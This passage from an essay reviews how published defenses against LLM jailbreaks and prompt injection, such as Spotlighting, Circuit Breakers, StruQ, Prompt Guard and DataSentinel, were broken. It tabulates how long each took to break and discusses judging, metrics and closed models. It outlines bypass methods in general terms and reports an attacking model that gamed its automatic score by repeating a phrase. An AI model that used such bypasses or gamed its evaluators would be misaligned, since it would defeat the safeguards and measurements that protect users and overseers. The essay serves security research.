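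Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them.

### Twelve defenses and 500 attackers

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported attacks on twelve defenses. They picked defenses that cover a range of techniques, so the twelve aren't a random sample:

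- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that try to recognise an attack and block it.
- DataSentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

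For each defense, the researchers chose the search methods they thought most likely to work. Some followed gradients, some trained a language model to attack by rewarding it for progress, and some had a language model repeatedly rewrite its most promising attempts. The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat 40 challenges from AgentDojo, a test suite where an AI agent handles simulated emails, chat messages and travel bookings.

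The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against Meta-SecAlign, for instance, they succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The success rate was lowest against PIGuard, at 71% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, compared with 100% for the same model without a defense. But PIGuard also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

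How often attacks succeed depends on the underlying model as well as the defense. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and between 47% and 81% of the time with one, depending on the defense. Some defenses therefore gave that model no measurable protection.

### Six days, one month, nineteen months

Other people had already broken six of the twelve defenses, and the first version of a seventh. Meta released that first version on 23 July 2024, according to its *Prompt Guard 86M* (2024). Six days later, Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024) described a simple way to bypass it, which worked 99.8% of the time according to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. Nasr's team tested the second version, which Meta released in April 2025 and described in *LlamaFirewall* (2025).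 SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025), an outside security researcher's account of testing that version, appeared on 3 June, long before October.

A robustness claim for Circuit Breakers, a defense for language models, was refuted in about a month. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) included tests of attacks that bypass ordinary text and change the numbers representing it inside the model, with no limit on the size of the change. It reported that these attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time on one model and 15.7% on another. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted these results because unlimited attacks of this kind should always succeed. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, they made three simple changes to the original attack and raised both rates to 100%. The defense's designers had shared their code and models and offered to help.

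*DataSentinel* (2025) reported that its detector missed at most 6% of adaptive attacks, except in one acknowledged weak case where it missed 87%. Before the main model reads any outside text, the detector gives the text to a second model with an instruction to repeat a secret word. If the second model fails to repeat the word, the detector flags the text, on the assumption that an injection distracted the model. Three months later, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that injected text can have a different effect when the check is present. In the worst case it reported for the defense, the detector missed 98.5% of the attacks.

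StruQ's lead author helped to expose its weakness in *SecAlign* (2024), which introduced a successor eight months later and reported that StruQ stopped simple attacks but was vulnerable to ones found by optimisation. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) claimed that its defence, RPO, held up even against attackers who knew about it. Four months later, a rival team was the first to report a failure of RPO. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) found that 78% of one kind of attack and 98% of another still got through on one model, although neither attack was designed for RPO.

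In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past eight defenses, including Prompt Sandwiching and Protect AI's detector, more than half the time (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). The detector caught 61% of the original attacks but at most 10% of the adaptive ones.

No one appears to have published an earlier break of the remaining defenses, though another automated attack from 2025 may have broken Meta-SecAlign first. The start dates for three of these defenses come from *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), *MELON* (2025) and *InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced PIGuard under its original name. The last column of the table gives the attack success rates that Nasr's team reported. Where they tested several models, it gives the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

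| Defense | First public | First published break | Interval | Success, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | Nasr and colleagues | 19 months | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 2023 or earlier | Zhan and colleagues, March 2025 | At least 14 months | 95% |
| RPO | January 2024 | *Defensive Prompt Patch*, May 2024 | 4 months | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | June 2024 | Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024 | 1 month | 100% |
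| StruQ | February 2024 | *SecAlign*, October 2024 | 8 months | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | July 2025 | Nasr and colleagues, if not earlier | At most 3 months | 96% |
| Protect AI (version 2) | April 2024 | Zhan and colleagues, March 2025 | 11 months | 90% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | April 2025 | Nasr and colleagues, if not earlier | At most 6 months | 94% |
| PIGuard | October 2024 | Nasr and colleagues | 12 months | 71% |
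| Model Armor | No founding paper | Nasr and colleagues, if not earlier | Unknown | 90% |
| DataSentinel | April 2025 | Choudhary and colleagues, July 2025 | 3 months | Over 80% |
| MELON | February 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | 8 months | 89% |

The median of the eleven known intervals is eight months, and the three inexact ones can't change it. For image defenses, the median was five and a half months, or eight with the honeypot defense included. With so few cases, the difference is too small to show that correction has slowed.

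If we dated every break to the 2025 study instead, the median would be sixteen months. We should give that figure some weight because several of the earlier breaks were narrower. Zhan's team tested Prompt Sandwiching only on a small, older model, and Schwinn and Geisler admit that attackers can't alter the internal numbers of a company's private model. Someone using Circuit Breakers to stop ordinary typed jailbreaks had less reason to worry in July 2024 than in October 2025.

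The attackers were also a more varied group. Nicholas Carlini took part in every refutation of an image defense in the earlier table but in none of the seven earlier breaks here. Some researchers have worked on both attacks and defenses. David Wagner helped break defensive distillation and later co-designed StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin co-designed StruQ and was then a main contributor to the study that broke it in every case tested.

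### What counts as harm?

Rando and colleagues argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models. A wrong label on an image is easy to recognise, but a jailbreak succeeds when the model produces something harmful, and nobody has formally defined "harmful". If a model gives vague or useless instructions for a bomb, the attacker can claim a successful jailbreak while the developer calls the answer harmless. People without specialist knowledge can't reliably tell whether such instructions would work.

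This affects prompt injection much less. The attacker usually wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the agent did it. Rando's team concede that the goal is often clear in such cases, but point out that realistic test environments are expensive to build.

Researchers can also disagree about the failure rate even when they agree on every individual result. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides successful jailbreaks by total attempts. By that measure, single-message persuasion attacks succeeded 3% of the time against Opus 4.8. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, 100 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97^100). Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would differ. Still, a developer could honestly report a very low rate for a model that a patient attacker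 can nearly always jailbreak.

The contest produced the same kind of discrepancy. Between 0% and 44% of submissions against defended systems succeeded, depending on the challenge, but someone eventually beat every challenge. The same defense could look strong or weak to readers who see only one of these figures.

### Judges that make mistakes

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a jailbreak worked, because reading thousands of answers by hand is impractical. Rando and colleagues warn that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, which exaggerates the attack's success. A judge can also make a defense look stronger than it is. If the defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have flagged and let through the harmful ones that the judge also misses.

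Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of their judge's labels by hand. One of the 20 answers labeled harmful was harmless, and three of the 20 labeled harmless were harmful. Such error rates matter little when an attack succeeds every time against a defense that was claimed to stop most attacks, but they could decide a dispute over a difference of a few percentage points.

Attacks can also exploit an automatic score. While testing StruQ, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model had learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything useful about the defense. They checked all the attacks by hand to rule out such cases. In the contest, the automatic check of the agent's actions sometimes failed too, and human judges had to settle appeals. Attacks on image classifiers rarely need this human review.

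### Models that change without notice

Many important language models run only on their developers' computers, so outsiders can't keep a copy for later checks. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update these models without saying so. If an attack then stops working, an outsider can't tell whether the company fixed the underlying weakness, blocked that particular wording or changed something unrelated. Nobody can then confirm the original refutation, even if it was correct.

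Companies also expect researchers to warn them before publishing. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors, including one that Microsoft runs as a closed service. They told the companies about their methods over fourteen months, from February 2024 to April 2025. Some of the detectors came out during that period, so the delay varied, but it was potentially much longer than the six weeks Carlini waited before publishing his attacks on Sabre.

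Their results also show how much the verdict on a detector can depend on the attack used to test it. Changing individual characters got prompt injections past the first Prompt Guard about 70% of the time, whereas more elaborate methods that replace or misspell important words succeeded less than 3% of the time. A tester who tried only the word-based methods would have concluded that the detector worked well.

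### People against programs

Programs find adversarial images far better than people do, but people still have an advantage in attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the contest's participants in 29 cases where both had attacked the same defended model. The search succeeded in 69% of the cases, while at least one person succeeded in every case.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it sets a single run of the program against up to several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The program would probably also have done better with several runs, since its results varied a lot between runs.

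Correction slows if researchers can't tell whether a defense works until many people have attacked it. The maintainers of a leaderboard like RobustBench can't run a contest for every new defense. And we learn little from a failed automated attack if a person might break the same defense within hours.

### Is the pessimism justified?

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own view, one of which is that problems look harder because researchers have moved from artificial puzzles to real security. That may be true, and real attackers don't limit themselves to tiny changes, but the artificial limits also made refutations easy to check. The paper recommends that researchers who want scientific understanding choose narrow, well-defined problems and say so, while others study practical dangers that are hard to measure.

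Rando's team dispute another objection, that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images because a model only has to avoid certain answers in every situation. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful question into parts that look harmless, so "never give this answer" is much harder to define or test than it sounds.

Some companies think it is enough to make attacks fail more often by combining several safeguards and keeping the details secret. According to the paper, this has protected users, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. A recent experiment supports both points. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector blocked about 95% of the original injections on web pages. When attackers could adapt and try up to 64 times, the detector lowered their success rate only from 94% to 84%. But it raised the average number of attempts from about 10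 to 17, which might give a company more chances to notice the attack.

Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando's team agree that this may be true for typical attacks, but they see much less progress against the worst ones. In the 2025 study, for example, an adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against undefended GPT-5 Mini, although AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on it.

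### Faster attacks and more cautious claims

Automated attacks are improving, which could reduce the need for human experts. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacking model on only 100 examples and tested it on the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time on the first attempt and 100% within ten attempts, compared with 48% and 70% for an earlier program. Public contests also help improve automated attacks. *IterInject* (2026) starts its automated search from 27 strategies that other researchers had extracted from contest submissions.

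Some programs do less well. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reported only about 22% success against the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, where Nasr's team had reached 96%. The two teams used different tasks and methods, so both figures could be correct. But if the weaker attack had come first, the defense would have looked fairly sound.

Some designers now attack their own defenses much harder. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that 2.9% of fixed attacks and 7.5% of adaptive ones succeeded. A version trained only on fixed attacks let through half of the adaptive ones, so the designers caught the kind of error that outsiders used to find. *Heads of Security* (2026) likewise reports tests with attackers trained against its own defense. These are still the designers' own tests, and an outside team could find something they missed.

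Other defenses avoid the problem by restricting what the model can do. In CaMeL, for example, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add steps to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such defenses out because their attack would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Several of them, including Carlini and Tramèr, had helped design CaMeL, but their reason for the exclusion seems sound. They also acknowledge that CaMeL suits only some tasks. Like the guarantees for image classifiers, it protects against a limited set of attacks and makes the system somewhat less useful.

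Defense designers have responded to breaks in different ways. Meta acknowledged the attack on the first Prompt Guard and said it was working on a fix, according to SC Media. *Meta-SecAlign* has since added newer models and still reports low attack success rates, such as 2.2% for one model on AgentDojo. That figure comes from fixed attacks, so it isn't evidence against the 96% result.

### Cost and decisiveness

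Testing a defense is still cheap compared with medicine or large psychology projects. In the 2025 study, successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 queries to the defended model. The contest paid about $500 in prizes per challenge, not counting staff or computing, while each replicated cancer experiment cost roughly $53,000. But the cost advantage has shrunk, because some of the study's automated attacks relied on a private model without safety training that most outsiders can't obtain, and testers may need many skilled people when automated attacks fail.

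A break is still decisive when anyone can download the target model and a program can check whether the attack worked, as with many prompt injections. It is less decisive for jailbreaks, where both sides can argue about whether an answer was harmful. For closed models, other researchers may be able to check a break only until the company next updates the model.
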